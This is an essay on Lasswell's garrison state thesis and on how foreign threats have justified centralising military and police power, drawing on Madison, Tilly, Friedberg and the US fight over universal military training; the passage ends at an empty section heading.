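# The garrison state thesis and foreign threats as a justification for centralizing force

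## The question and the terms it needs

The garrison state thesis holds that a country living under foreign threat for long enough may end up governed by its soldiers and police. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell named the idea in 1941, but the worry is much older. In May 1798 James Madison, one of the chief framers of the United States Constitution, wrote to Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, that "the loss of liberty at home" is perhaps always due to "provisions against danger, real or pretended, from abroad".

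The letter came out of a party quarrel. French ships were seizing American merchant vessels, and the Federalists, the party of President John Adams, were preparing for war. Within weeks Congress passed the Alien and Sedition Acts, which let the president expel foreigners he judged dangerous and made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government. According to the article *Alien and Sedition Acts*, Adams agreed with a newspaper that wanted a sedition law against "our own rogues" and an alien law against the foreign ones who would come to help them. Madison and Jefferson led the opposition, whose supporters stood to suffer from the sedition law. The sentence is therefore a partisan's maxim, softened by a "perhaps", and it proves nothing by itself. It is useful because it combines several claims.

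Madison gives his reasoning in the sentence just before it, which AZ Quotes reproduces from a 1997 selection of his writings. He thought foreign relations the easiest of a government's duties to abuse, because officials can hide news from abroad or release parts of it when it suits them, and because the public judges foreign matters less well, and with more prejudice, than domestic ones.

A blunter line also circulates under Madison's name, saying that tyranny will come to America disguised as a fight against a foreign enemy. Popik, in *If Tyranny and Oppression come to this land*, found no evidence that Madison said it, and the earliest printing Popik gives is from November 2001. The false version leaves out the word "real", which matters because Madison worried about honest defence against actual enemies as well as deceit.

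### Three claims inside one sentence

The first claim is that foreign threats cause power to concentrate, which can happen without anyone lying. A country with a dangerous neighbour needs a large army, the army needs taxes and obedience, and both tend to strengthen whoever commands it. Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author on the *Federalist* essays and later his political opponent, made this argument about Britain, basing it on geography and hardly at all on the motives of kings. *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (The National Interest, 2021) quotes a passage in which Hamilton credited much of Britain's liberty to the sea and a strong navy, which spared the country a big army at home. Hamilton thought that if Britain had been on the continent, it would probably have fallen to "the absolute power of a single man".

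A separate claim is that leaders exaggerate or invent threats to gather power. Madison and Jefferson made this accusation repeatedly in their letters that spring. On 3 June 1798 Madison, in *The Writings, vol. 6*, complained that the president's party pressed for war "in proportion to the apparent chance of avoiding it". Later that month Jefferson, in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, told Madison about a Dr Logan, who had sailed for Hamburg on a trip he had wanted to make for a year and had foolishly kept quiet about it. The "war hawks", as Jefferson called them, spread the story that Logan had gone to fetch a French army, and people in the city panicked. Jefferson believed that his opponents' whole system was "to keep up an alarm". These are private letters from men on the losing side, so they are good evidence of what the opposition suspected but weaker evidence of what the government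 intended.

The remaining claim is that governments later turn powers they gained against foreigners on their own citizens. Madison said something close to this in 1787, when he remarked, in a line that Popik accepts as genuine, that the means of defence against foreign danger had always been "the instruments of tyranny at home". The Virginia General Assembly made the legal version of the argument in its address to the people of the state in January 1799. It reasoned that if mere suspicion that foreigners are dangerous can justify the power Congress had taken over them, the same suspicion will justify the same power over the native-born, because nothing in the Constitution separated the two cases. This argument is about precedent, so it would hold even if every foreigner whom Adams might have judged dangerous had been a spy.

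People often treat these claims as one and so answer the wrong one. A government accused of abusing its powers will point out that the enemy exists. That is a good reply to the charge that it invented the threat, but not to the other two claims, because a real enemy can still increase a government's power and the government can still turn that power inward. Similarly, proof that a leader lied about a threat does not show that the lie gained the government any power, because a legislature may have refused the request or a court may have struck the measure down. A state might also arm itself heavily against a real enemy for decades, under honest leaders, without ever sending soldiers against its own people.

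The claims also require different evidence. Testing whether threat concentrates power requires comparing many countries, or one country over a long time, to see whether greater danger went with more centralization. Testing whether officials exaggerated a threat requires finding out what they knew when they spoke, and the records are often closed, which is Madison's point about secrecy. Testing whether power turned inward requires tracing a particular law, police unit or weapon from the state's purpose in acquiring it to the people the state used it on.

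### Force abroad and force at home

A state uses external force against enemies in war and internal force, mostly through the police, on people who live under its own rule. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, the rules on force are more restrictive in law enforcement than in war. Under its guidance, officers may use force only as a last resort and when strictly necessary, and the state must have set out in advance who may use it, when and how.

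Lawyers speak of "necessity" and "proportionality" in both war and policing, but *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts on the Rules*, an article in the *Netherlands International Law Review*, stresses that their meanings differ. Broadly, a soldier in battle may shoot an enemy fighter who is threatening nobody at that moment, and proportionality protects the civilians nearby. A police officer must weigh the harm to the suspect as well, and normally may not kill one who poses no immediate danger to life.

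How a person is classified therefore matters a great deal. A state that convinces itself, or its courts, that some of its citizens are an internal enemy, meaning agents or allies of a foreign one, has a reason to apply the looser rules to them. War does not automatically permit this. In the ICRC's account, human rights law applies in wartime as well as in peace, while the law of war applies only during armed conflict. But the ICRC's *Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (2014) observes that armies increasingly have to keep public order as well as fight, especially in civil wars and occupations, and that it is sometimes difficult to tell which they are doing.

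Each kind of force has its own checks, meaning the people or bodies whose approval or review the state needs before or after it uses force. For war, the most important check has usually been the legislature. Madison wrote to Jefferson on 2 April 1798 that the Constitution gave the question of war to Congress because the executive is the branch "most interested in war, & most prone to it". He also saw that a vote in Congress would be a weak check if it rested on the president's opinion of the danger without the facts and proofs behind it, so he wanted Congress to insist on seeing the intelligence. Legislatures can also limit war by refusing to fund it, since an unpaid army does not stay in the field for long.

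Courts restrain policing much more than they restrain war. In policing, judges work case by case. They issue warrants, free people the police have no lawful ground to hold, try the accused, and can punish an officer who fired without cause. They seldom rule on whether to fight a war or whom to bomb. A legislature approves a war as a whole, and thousands of separate killings follow from that one approval.

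Both kinds of force have a chain of command, in which orders pass from a civilian minister or president down through ranks of officers, each of whom answers to someone for carrying them out. This chain restrains a private who wants to loot, but it restrains the person at the top only if officers lower down will question an order or insist on having it in writing.

The individual soldier or police officer is the last check on the use of force, because they can refuse an order. Many armies oblige their members to disobey plainly criminal orders, but the practical obstacle may matter more than the legal one. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs many people to cooperate. Some of them may have relatives in the crowd, and any of them may hesitate. This check doesn't depend on a statute, and a ruler cannot easily remove it while the force still consists of people.

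Force designed for one setting causes problems when it is used in the other without the checks that belong there. The Virginia Assembly made this complaint about the Alien Act. It objected that the law did without juries, punished without trial, and gave the president "despotic power over a numerous class of men". Congress had voted for the act, so the check that suits war had worked. But the courts, which ought to stand between a government and the person it wants to remove, had no part in it.

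### Emergency, martial law and pretext

A state of emergency is a legal condition that gives the government extra powers and suspends some rights. Governments declare one for floods and epidemics as well as for riots and wars. The cabinet may then be able to impose curfews, ban meetings or hold people without charge, but civilians remain in office and the police usually continue to do the policing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject, lets a state suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and the ban on torture can never be suspended. Declaring an emergency does not by itself create an armed conflict, and the ICRC's *Violence and the Use of Force* treats the two separately, covering states of emergency in the same chapter as demonstrations and internal disturbances.

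Martial law is rule in which the military takes over some or all policing and courts. A state of emergency instead changes what officials may do. For example, someone the police arrest under emergency powers may wait longer than usual to see a judge, while under martial law both the person making the arrest and the judge may be military officers.

National laws do not follow this usage, so the official label is a poor guide. Russian law reserves martial law for foreign aggression or the threat of it, and the state of emergency for internal trouble. Turkey's 1982 constitution provided for four kinds of extraordinary rule, including martial law, until a 2017 amendment abolished martial law and merged the rest into a single state of emergency. Historians and lawyers have used "martial law" for so many arrangements that it has no settled legal definition. It is safer to ask who commands the armed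 men in the street, which courts a prisoner can turn to, and whether anyone outside the government can end the arrangement.

Either condition can be a sensible answer to a crisis, and either can be imposed on a pretext. A pretext is a stated reason for a measure that is not the real one, whether or not the stated danger exists. It differs from exaggeration, which misstates the danger rather than the motive. Suppose foreign agents are sabotaging a country's railways, and its president cites the sabotage to close a newspaper that has embarrassed the president for years and has no link to the saboteurs. Even if everything the president says about the railways is true, the closure is pretextual, because the president already wanted it and used the sabotage as an excuse.

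Real threats make the best pretexts because they can't be exposed as inventions, and critics who question the measure seem to be denying the danger. The Virginia Assembly warned in its 1799 address that telling people to put up with abuses at home until the foreign danger has passed is "an artifice which may be forever used", because those in power can always produce another difficulty. The Assembly saw no contradiction in urging Virginians, in the same address, to remember that danger could come from abroad and to repel any invasion together.

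Officials usually have mixed motives and rarely write down the discreditable ones. The useful test is whether the government would have taken the measure without the threat. Outsiders have some evidence that it would have if the plan predates the threat, if the measure falls hardest on people unconnected with the enemy, or if it outlasts the crisis. None of these signs is conclusive alone, since a prudent government also draws up plans before it needs them.

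Power can also concentrate without a pretext. When President Dwight Eisenhower left office in 1961, he warned Americans against the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex, his term for the combined power of the armed forces and the arms industry. He believed the Soviet threat was real. The National Interest points out that the same speech defended a mighty military establishment as a necessity, and that the warning covered influence "whether sought or unsought".

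### Where the positions part

Writers on foreign danger and domestic power tend to take one of four positions, though many combine them. The first, which Lasswell's thesis expresses in its strongest form, is that threat itself drives centralization. If a state is in enough danger for long enough, authority will move to the people who handle weapons. The second is that institutions decide the outcome. Legislatures, courts and habits of civilian control that existed before the danger determine whether a threatened country hands power to its generals or only gives them more money. The third focuses on how an issue is declared a threat. Its proponents use the term securitization for getting an issue accepted as a threat to survival, so that measures outside the ordinary rules seem justified. The fourth is that concentrated power is sometimes right, because some emergencies will destroy a government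 that has to stop and consult, along with its citizens' liberties.

The two sides in the dispute between threat and institutions may agree that a danger is real but disagree about its effects. If threat determines the outcome, countries in similar peril should change in the same direction whatever their constitutions. If institutions determine it, those countries should diverge in ways their earlier arrangements predict. Students of securitization object that both camps take the danger as given, when somebody first had to call it a danger and an audience had to agree. On their view, the same event should have different consequences depending on who presents it and whether people believe them.

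Defenders of emergency power can accept nearly all of this. They disagree with the others about whether concentrating power is a loss, and their case depends heavily on whether governments give the power back. A few well-documented cases of governments doing so would show that it can happen, but not that citizens should count on it. The two sides also disagree about which mistake is worse. Someone who fears invasion more than usurpation will accept many false alarms, while Madison plainly feared usurpation more.

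The argument has come back because some military thinkers now expect a machine-speed adversary, whose automated systems are said to act faster than people can approve a response. Against such an enemy, the pause in which a legislator, a judge or a soldier might refuse looks like a weakness. A government that removes the pause from its defences abroad may find reasons to remove it at home.

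## Lasswell's garrison state: how lasting danger gives power to soldiers and police

Lasswell set out his thesis in full in *The Garrison State* in January 1941, when the United States was still at peace. He was writing from the Washington School of Psychiatry, and the article reflects this by giving fear and guilt as much space as armies. He asked readers to consider that the world might be moving towards "garrison states", countries in which the most powerful group is the specialists on violence, the people whose trade is armed force. Lasswell thought the soldier was replacing the businessman, whom he called the specialist on bargaining, as the most powerful figure. Before becoming a garrison state, a country might first pass through a period of rule by propagandists or by the officials of a single party.

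### A picture of the probable

Lasswell called this picture a "developmental construct". A researcher builds such a construct for a whole society, partly by imagination, and checks it against past trends and the results of experiments, whereas a statistician can extend a population curve by a fixed rule. Lasswell described the garrison state as probable but "not inevitable", and allowed that other pictures of the future might be likelier. He wanted scholars to attach a probability to each.

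Lasswell used the idea of the garrison state to decide what to study first. He reasoned that a scholar who values democracy should hurry to study whatever threatens its survival, just as anthropologists hurry to record small societies that are about to disappear.

This makes the thesis hard to refute as a whole, because one country that armed for decades and stayed free is compatible with almost any claim about what is probable. The steps in Lasswell's argument are easier to test because each is a causal claim.

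Lasswell defined the garrison state narrowly. The idea of military rule was old, and he credited the nineteenth-century social theorists Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer with making the military state one of the basic types of society. He was interested in military rule combined with modern industry and science, and in 1941 he knew of no example. He did not count the enormous authority that the great powers had given their armed forces in emergencies, because it lacked the "comparative permanence and acceptance" of a garrison state. For example, a general who runs the railways during a war, and is expected to give them back at the armistice, has not changed who governs the country. Lasswell also excluded military dictators in countries far from the industrial centres, who in his view merely borrowed pieces of modern technology. On a strict reading, many of the twentieth century's juntas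 are therefore not garrison states, although they can still be used to test particular steps in his argument.

### How danger moves power

Lasswell's argument begins with air power. In older wars the people who enlisted took the physical risk, while those at home stayed safe and supplied them. Air raids put everyone at risk, a change Lasswell called the "socialization of danger". The sea barrier that Hamilton had valued now gave less protection. Petersen (2003), in *Lecture 2*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, remarks that air power removed the line between soldier and civilian even for geographically safe states such as the United States. Lasswell argued that this gives military leaders a say in civilian life. If a raid can kill factory workers and stop production, the factory and the workers' morale become military matters. Those directing the fighting then have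 to consider how the whole society lives, and generals can take on this wider role without a coup.

Next, people come to judge every change, including changes to schools, wages and roads, by whether it helps the country fight, rather than by whether it pays, as they would in a business society. Civilians may still win arguments, but they have to win them on military grounds, where an officer's opinion counts for more.

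To apply the test, officers must understand what they are judging, so they learn to run factories, manage staff and handle public relations. Lasswell noticed that specialists on violence would, oddly, spend more and more time on peaceful skills. He thought persuasion would be the most important of these, because of industry more than war. Modern production splits people into thousands of jobs, and people in different jobs come to see the world differently. Assembly lines are also easy to sabotage. A government that needs everybody's effort therefore has to work constantly to shape their opinions, and Lasswell expected fear of attack to make that easier.

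In Lasswell's garrison state, plebiscites replace elections because they invite people only to agree, whereas elections let people form and express opinions. Rival parties disappear, and so do legislatures, except perhaps for an assembly that meets very briefly each year to hear ceremonial speeches and approve decisions the leaders have already made. The supreme authority and a council make the laws, and citizens who want something send petitions. Independent associations vanish, apart from secret ones. The rulers still speak in the name of the people, which Lasswell called "mystic" democracy. He distinguished it from "instrumental" democracy, in which many members of the state actually share power.

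The rulers would need willing workers and fighters, so they would narrow the largest differences in income and distribute safety fairly evenly, while keeping power in very few hands. They would abolish unemployment, at least as a word, because it makes millions of people feel useless. But if all work is public work, anyone who refuses a job is defying military discipline, and Lasswell wrote that such people would have "to obey or die".

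Lasswell expected most of the compulsion to fall on unskilled manual workers and on members of rival elites who had come under suspicion. Both groups would be put in labour gangs. The unskilled workers were losing value as machines replaced them in factories and armies, so the rulers would have less reason to treat them well. He also expected the rulers to use drugs to dull the critical faculties of people they held in low esteem.

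Lasswell thought the rest of the population would tolerate this because people brought up to obey have to suppress their own wish to rebel. The sight of a labour gang disturbs them, and the quickest relief is to decide that the prisoners must deserve it, since reserving judgment would mean giving some room to this wish. He also described a "startle pattern", a habit of alarm followed by prompt, commanding action, which he said is "carried over to the internal as well as to the external threat". A society that has trained itself to react instantly to enemy aircraft would react the same way to a strike or a dissident.

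Most of the argument about force at home depends on this step, but Lasswell offered the least evidence for it. His reasoning is psychoanalytic, and he cited no experiment or case. His footnotes on evidence concern the size of industrial classes and the output that the United States lost in the Depression. He did say scholars needed better data, particularly on the skills of ruling groups and on attempts to civilianize specialists on violence.

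### War scares

Lasswell's account begins with a real danger, but he also gave rulers a reason to keep it alive. Modern industry can produce far more than an army needs, and the specialists on violence want that capacity to go into weapons. They use war scares to persuade people to do without the houses and cars that the same factories could make. A scare wears out if no war follows, and Lasswell predicted that the rulers would then feel that some bloodshed was needed to restore obedience. They would regard a rise in civilian comforts as a sign of "frivolousness" and a danger to themselves.

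Lasswell also thought the garrison state could talk about war constantly but seldom fight one. Senior officers would be well paid, and a real war might force them to accept smaller differences in income for the sake of morale, so they would have a motive to prefer parades to battles. Ambitious junior officers and public discontent would push toward war.

With war scares added to the bomber and the startle pattern, the thesis includes all three claims in Madison's sentence. Scares differ from honest warnings in their timing. Scares should come when the public grows restless or the military budget is in trouble, while honest warnings should follow the enemy's movements.

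### From 1937 to 1962

Lasswell worked on the idea for twenty-five years. *Essays on the Garrison State* (Lasswell 1997), a posthumous collection, brings together the four main essays, which do not all describe the same thing.

The earliest essay, *Sino-Japanese crisis. The garrison state versus the civilian state* (Lasswell, 1937), came out in the year Japan began its full-scale war on China. It contrasted the two kinds of state in the setting of the Sino-Japanese conflict. By 1941, Lasswell referred to that essay as a preliminary discussion and wrote of the garrison state as something any industrial power might become. He still put Japan first in the order in which garrison states would appear, followed by Germany, Russia and the United States.

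In 1950, during the Cold War, Lasswell wrote of a "garrison-prison state" and included the police alongside the army. He now described a slower process in which soldiers and policemen begin as advisers to the civilian government and gain stature through an unending crisis, even in countries with strong traditions of civilian supremacy. This explains better than the 1941 article how a democracy might start to become a garrison state, because each increase in the advisers' influence can look reasonable when it happens.

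Lasswell's 1962 essay "The Garrison State Hypothesis Today" kept his central expectation that the world was moving towards domination by specialists on violence. He still thought that the conditions for the garrison state would probably be fulfilled, although some people hoped that nuclear weapons were so destructive that nations would have to unite. But his picture of the garrison state changed greatly. In 1941 he had written that legislatures and rival parties would disappear. In the later version, the forms of democracy, including elections and a parliament, can survive while effective power belongs to an elite of military men and militarized civilians, meaning politicians and officials who have taken on the soldier's outlook and priorities.

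### What the thesis predicts

The essays contain few statements that a historian or statistician could check directly, but it is possible to draw some out of the argument:

1. Countries in greater and longer external danger should have more centralized governments than safer countries with similar institutions, and the same country should centralize as its danger grows.
2. Duration should matter separately from intensity. A short war, however terrible, should leave less behind than decades of tension, because lasting authority depends on people coming to accept it as normal.
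3. Soldiers, police and intelligence officials should gain posts and win more of their disputes with civilian ministers, including disputes about subjects outside defence.
4. Legislatures should lose real decisions. On the 1941 version they close or become ceremonial. On the 1962 version they stay open, and the evidence has to come from who settled the important questions.
5. Governments should turn compulsion first on people with little standing and on suspected rivals, and should treat internal opposition with methods or legal powers that they acquired against foreign enemies.
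6. Leaders should sound the alarm more often when public consent weakens, whether or not the enemy has become more dangerous.
7. People who feel under threat should become readier to approve harsh measures against suspects at home, and less willing to wait for evidence about them.

Lasswell's prediction about duration most clearly distinguishes his thesis from the simpler view that wars make governments bigger. His prediction about public approval is the easiest to study in an experiment, because a researcher can describe a threat to some people but not others and compare their answers.

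A country may satisfy several of these criteria without becoming a garrison state. Heavy defence spending alone satisfies none of them. Lasswell expected a garrison state to spend heavily on arms, but so would a democracy that sensibly chose to deter a dangerous neighbour.

### Attempts to measure it

In Lasswell's account, people must first expect violence, believing that war is likely and will remain so. Fitch (1985), in *The Garrison State in America*, looked for that expectation in the United States. He used content analysis, scoring presidents' State of the Union messages since 1946 by fixed rules to track changes over time. He also compared the messages with opinion data.

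Each president speaks on a similar occasion to a similar audience, so a change in the amount of talk about war is unlikely to come from a change in the type of document. The opinion data help because a president's message is better evidence of what the White House wants people to fear than of what they do fear. But the design tests only the first step of Lasswell's argument, the expectation of violence. If that expectation rose and fell with events, the steady pressure he assumed was missing. If it stayed high for decades, his starting condition held in one country, but a researcher would still have to find out whether soldiers and police gained power as a result. The messages alone also cannot separate a war scare from a justified warning, which would require a yearly measure, independent of the president, of how dangerous the Soviet Union was.

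The Graduate Institute's *Garrison State Project*, which the political scientist David Sylvan led from 2015 to 2019, tried to measure the garrison state in seven democracies over almost seventy years. They included large and small countries, neutrals and members of alliances, and countries with and without colonies, so a trend that appears in all of them cannot be explained by one alliance or one empire. The research was difficult because much of what specialists on violence do leaves no public record. Governments classify the documents, many of the officials are dead, and most countries hide the budgets of their intelligence agencies among dozens of other items. The project also used a milder definition than Lasswell's of 1941. It covered democracies whose security organizations grow, become more active and face less and less oversight, even if no general is in or near the cabinet.

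Rubinson (2024), in *Measuring Garrison States in International Politics*, used public data to build an index of garrison states for 1990 to 2020. It combines the size of the armed forces, military spending as a share of the economy, the arms trade, terrorist attacks, recurring armed conflict, officers in the cabinet and scores for civilian control. Principal components analysis, a statistical technique, gives the most weight to the measures that vary together across countries. Israel ranks first, followed by Pakistan, Iraq and Myanmar.

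This index is a flawed test of Lasswell's thesis because its score includes terrorist attacks and recurring conflicts, which are part of the danger that is supposed to produce a garrison state. Using it to test whether danger creates garrison states would partly mean comparing danger with itself. *Multidimensional Measures of Militarization (M3)*, a dataset of thirty indicators over the same three decades, is more promising because it distinguishes material, political and societal militarization. A researcher can then test whether countries with large arsenals also give officers political power. Lasswell's argument depends on that link, and combining the two in a single score assumes it.

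### Objections to the construct

Rubinson complains that writers have applied the label "garrison state" to countries as different as the United States, North Korea, Singapore and Lebanon without agreeing on what qualifies a state for it. In his 1941 article, Lasswell never said how much power specialists on violence must hold, or for how long. The problem is visible in Rubinson's own ranking, which places Israel, where voters choose the government, above Myanmar, where the army ignored the result of the 1990 election. Rubinson considers whether a score of 70 or 80 per cent should qualify a state and concludes that any cutoff would be arbitrary.

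Lasswell might reasonably have answered that he was describing a trend and did not need a threshold for when a country becomes a garrison state. That answer fits the gradual process in his 1950 essay. But without a threshold, a believer can count every new security agency as progress towards the garrison state and never has to name a country that has turned back. Testing each prediction separately avoids some of this problem, since researchers can check, for example, whether a legislature recovers its powers after a crisis.

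A more damaging objection is that people other than soldiers and police turned out to be in charge. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist who wrote about totalitarian government in the same period, unlike Lasswell put the party at the centre of such regimes and saw soldiers and police as among those it controlled. Later dictatorships raise the same doubt. *Managing insecurity through institutionalized militarization* (2026) describes Eritrea as a "garrison police state", but President Isaias Afwerki has held power alone there since 1993, ruling through surveillance and putting executive authority above the law. Elsewhere, elected civilians have sent police or troops against their opponents without giving up any authority to the officers.

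Lasswell had partly answered this objection in 1941, when he allowed for rule by propagandists and party officials as a transitional stage and asked whether a more civilian elite would make a garrison state less harmful to people. His 1962 idea of militarized civilians answers the objection much more fully, but it also makes the thesis easier to confirm. If a minister who has never worn a uniform counts as part of the military elite because he thinks like a general, then any hawkish cabinet is evidence for the thesis. Its defenders therefore have to show that such ministers hold power because of the danger, or that they defer to the security services when the two disagree.

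Other critics doubt the link between threat and military power. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, accepts that the threat of war usually strengthens states but argues that American suspicion of government kept the United States from becoming a garrison state. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, reverses Lasswell's prediction, arguing that when ministers and officers disagree, civilians win most reliably if the danger comes mainly from abroad. A foreign enemy tends to unite politicians, bring in leaders who understand defence, and keep the army looking outwards. Civilian control is weakest when the main threat is internal, above all when officers believe that politicians and society threaten the army itself. Stanislaw Andreski, a sociologist whom Desch contrasts with Lasswell, had argued that soldiers with no war to fight or prepare for will be tempted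 to meddle in politics.

Desch's theory directly contradicts the 1941 article, at least about officers, but it is less of a threat to the 1962 version. Suppose militarized civilians run a country, agree with their generals about nearly everything and win the few disputes that arise. Civilian control is firm by Desch's measure, but the country may still be a garrison state by Lasswell's later one. Desch and Lasswell also disagree about how foreign and domestic danger are related. Desch treats them as separate quantities, each of which can be high or low, though he grants that in peacetime threats are partly a matter of perception. Lasswell's startle pattern is a claim that foreign danger turns into domestic danger, as people who live in fear of an enemy abroad begin to see that enemy among their neighbours. Where that happens, a country can move from conditions in which Desch expects the army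 to obey to conditions in which he expects serious trouble, although nothing abroad has changed.

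## Why some threatened states kept civilian limits

War can limit rulers as well as strengthen them. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly explained how in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it, and he thought many governments fitted the definition because they commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war. But he was mainly interested in what rulers had to build to fight. A lord who wanted to defeat his rivals needed men, weapons, food and money. To get them, he needed tax collectors, police and courts, and he had to disarm local magnates who kept their own troops. Much of this apparatus outlasted the war. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and Tilly observed that taxes and debt rarely fell back after wars,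 which some scholars call a ratchet effect.

Where taxpayers and recruits resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which later restricted how the state could tax and fight. Resistance achieved most when part of the ruling class joined it. In Tilly's example, the gentry's mobilization against Charles I changed English political institutions far more than any of the rebellions under the Tudors. The source of revenue also mattered. England raised a large share of its revenue from customs and excise, which cost less to collect than land taxes, and managed with a small tax administration. Brandenburg-Prussia tried to match the armies of larger neighbours from a small population, and the effort militarized much of German social life.

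On this account, danger pushes every state to arm, but the terms on which a ruler gets money and soldiers determine how far anyone can restrain the ruler later. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century got weapons and military training from a foreign patron, so their rulers could avoid this bargaining, and their armies grew without the struggles that had made European rulers answerable to courts and assemblies. Tilly thought such armies easily overshadow every other organization in the country. He admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and it is better read as proposing a mechanism than as testing one. A better test is a country that already had strong limits on its government when a lasting danger arose.

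### Five ways to arm a country

Friedberg treats the United States as such a country. For a century and a half it faced few immediate military threats and never developed a strong central state of the European kind. The Second World War ended that isolation. Between 1945 and about 1961 the government built lasting arrangements for turning national wealth into military power, and Friedberg asks why they took the form they did. He compares each arrangement with the alternatives that had significant support and a real chance of adoption. He argues that in every area the main alternative would have demanded more from society and given the central state more power.

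The Claremont Review of Books lists most of the losing options in its review of the book, and the historian Victor Davis Hanson describes what happened instead in the Washington Examiner's *Fortress America*.

| What the government needed | More statist option that lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Higher taxes | Tax cuts as frequent as tax rises; defence spending mostly below 10 per cent of national product in the 1950s and 1960s |
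| Manpower | A year of military training for all young men | A draft that took 6 per cent of eligible young men in 1953 and under 0.5 per cent by 1960 |
| Supporting industries | Central planning, wider tariffs and subsidies | Few high tariffs; local resistance to plans for dispersing factories |
| Arms production | Weapons from public factories | Mostly private suppliers, as with the M-16 rifle and the Pershing missile |
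| Research | A centralized public programme | Competitive contracts with universities and private laboratories |

Hanson admires the book but expects critics to ask how private a company is if it depends on government research contracts and employs former officers as salesmen. This objection is strongest against the rows on arms and research. Private ownership shows that the government ran fewer factories, but it doesn't show that the armed forces had less influence over the people who ran them. Lasswell's later picture of militarized civilians would fit such a company well.

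### The defeat of universal military training

In the fight over manpower, a more statist option lost despite powerful backing. In October 1945 President Harry Truman asked Congress for universal military training. According to his speech (Truman Library, 1945), every young man would train for a year, starting at eighteen or when he left high school, and then spend six years in a general reserve. Only total physical disqualification would exempt him from training.

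Truman denied that his plan for compulsory training was conscription, because the trainees would remain civilians and only an act of Congress could call them into the forces. He told people who feared that it would create "a powerful military caste" that the plan would train citizens and let the country rely on a fairly small professional force. Supporters could therefore claim to be upholding the American suspicion of standing armies, even though they wanted the state to require a year of training from every young man.

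Historian Amy Rutenberg, in the National WWII Museum's *Military Service and the Draft Post-World War II*, describes a formidable list of supporters for the plan, including General George Marshall, Admiral Chester Nimitz and Eisenhower. In Gallup polls from 1945 to 1956, more than 65 per cent of the public consistently favoured it, but few people considered it a priority.

Opponents of universal military training cared much more about the issue than its supporters did. Pacifists thought that a huge trained population would make war more likely. Teachers and clergy worried about boys leaving school for camps full of drink and gambling, and some feared that military discipline would prepare them for fascism. Civil rights advocates would not support training in a segregated army, while segregationists opposed any plan that might integrate it. Senator Robert Taft of Ohio led conservatives who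 saw the plan as government overreach. Many opponents granted that it might produce a more efficient army. The American Historical Association's *Shall We Have Universal Military Training?* (1944) summarized their view that the harm to individuals and eventually to the state outweighed that gain.

In 1947 a presidential commission endorsed universal military training, and the Army ran a trial unit at Fort Knox and invited hundreds of reporters and civic leaders to see it. Congress let the wartime draft expire, in theory to make way for universal training, but the training bills stalled. Without the threat of the draft, too few young men enlisted. When communists took power in Czechoslovakia in early 1948, the forces were almost 150,000 men short. Truman asked Congress to restore the draft and signed a new draft law that June.

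The Korean War revived the idea of universal military training. In 1951 Congress accepted it in principle, now with six months of training followed by seven and a half years in the reserves or National Guard, but it still had to pass a bill to start the programme. Time reported how that bill failed in the House of Representatives in March 1952. Carl Vinson, who was managing it for the administration, tried to win votes by offering to delay training until the draft ended and to let the programme expire in 1958. Dewey Short of Missouri pointed out that supporters had said training must begin at once, so that a growing reserve could replace drafted men. "If we never begin U.M.T., we will not have to end it," he told the House. Members adopted Vinson's amendment by 126 to 19, then voted 236 to 162 to send the whole bill back to committee, despite a cable from Eisenhower supporting it. Earlier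 that afternoon, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Sends UMT Measure Back to Committee Stage*, they had voted 150 to 145 to replace it with compulsory training in schools, before reversing themselves.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Men at Arms?* (1960), attributed the defeat of universal training to farm, labour, church and women's groups with great influence in Congress. He thought the policy had come close to adoption in 1947 and 1948 and again in 1951 and 1952, which supports Friedberg's claim that the losing options were serious. Huntington also thought it was the wrong policy, and that Congress had avoided it because of groups with no interest in strategy. He argued that universal training would have prepared the country for another war like the Second World War, when it needed a professional force ready for immediate use.

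This episode is good evidence that a president, the generals and two-thirds of the public could want universal military training for years without getting it, but weaker evidence that institutions kept the state out of people's lives. Congress restored the draft within months of the Czech crisis, and by 1952 the draft for Korea had taken nearly all the young men who would have gone to the training camps. The foreign threat did lead to compulsory service, and opposition in Congress affected its form and extent.

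### Institutions, interests and belief

Friedberg attributes such outcomes to the structure of American government, the strength of interest groups, and ideas about the proper role of the state, giving most weight to structure and ideas. Because the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress, any plan to centralize must get past legislators who do not answer to the president. This helps organized minorities, which may be able to block a bill even when they cannot persuade the country.

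Anti-statist ideas were useful to these groups. In the early Cold War, politicians could gain an advantage by making an opponent's plan look like a step towards Soviet methods, whether or not the comparison was fair. Friedberg insists that many officials also believed the ideas and restrained themselves. Such restraint was unusual, since national leaders elsewhere have often been the most determined builders of state power. Hanson's review cites Charles Wilson and Rowland Hughes, two members of Eisenhower's administration who repeatedly shelved proposals for government control of industry.

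Friedberg notes that many southern Democrats who wanted a weak federal government were racists, and that some midwestern Republicans who wanted a smaller military budget were isolationists. He thinks the results for the United States and its allies might have been catastrophic if the most determined anti-statists had won.

Huntington's account of the reserves shows a weakness in the argument that divided institutions limit military growth. In 1958 Eisenhower's administration proposed cutting the Army National Guard from 400,000 men to 360,000. Governors, congressmen and reserve organizations protested, and Congress made 400,000 the legal minimum. The congressman who had sponsored the reserve law said that a hundred-man reserve unit brought more than $25,000 a year into its local economy. The same separate powers and strong interest groups that had helped defeat universal training now prevented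 the president from shrinking a force he thought too big. Divided government helps organized groups protect what they want to keep, which can include soldiers' jobs. Friedberg needs anti-statist belief as well as divided institutions to explain why opponents of a larger state usually won.

### Smaller than it might have been

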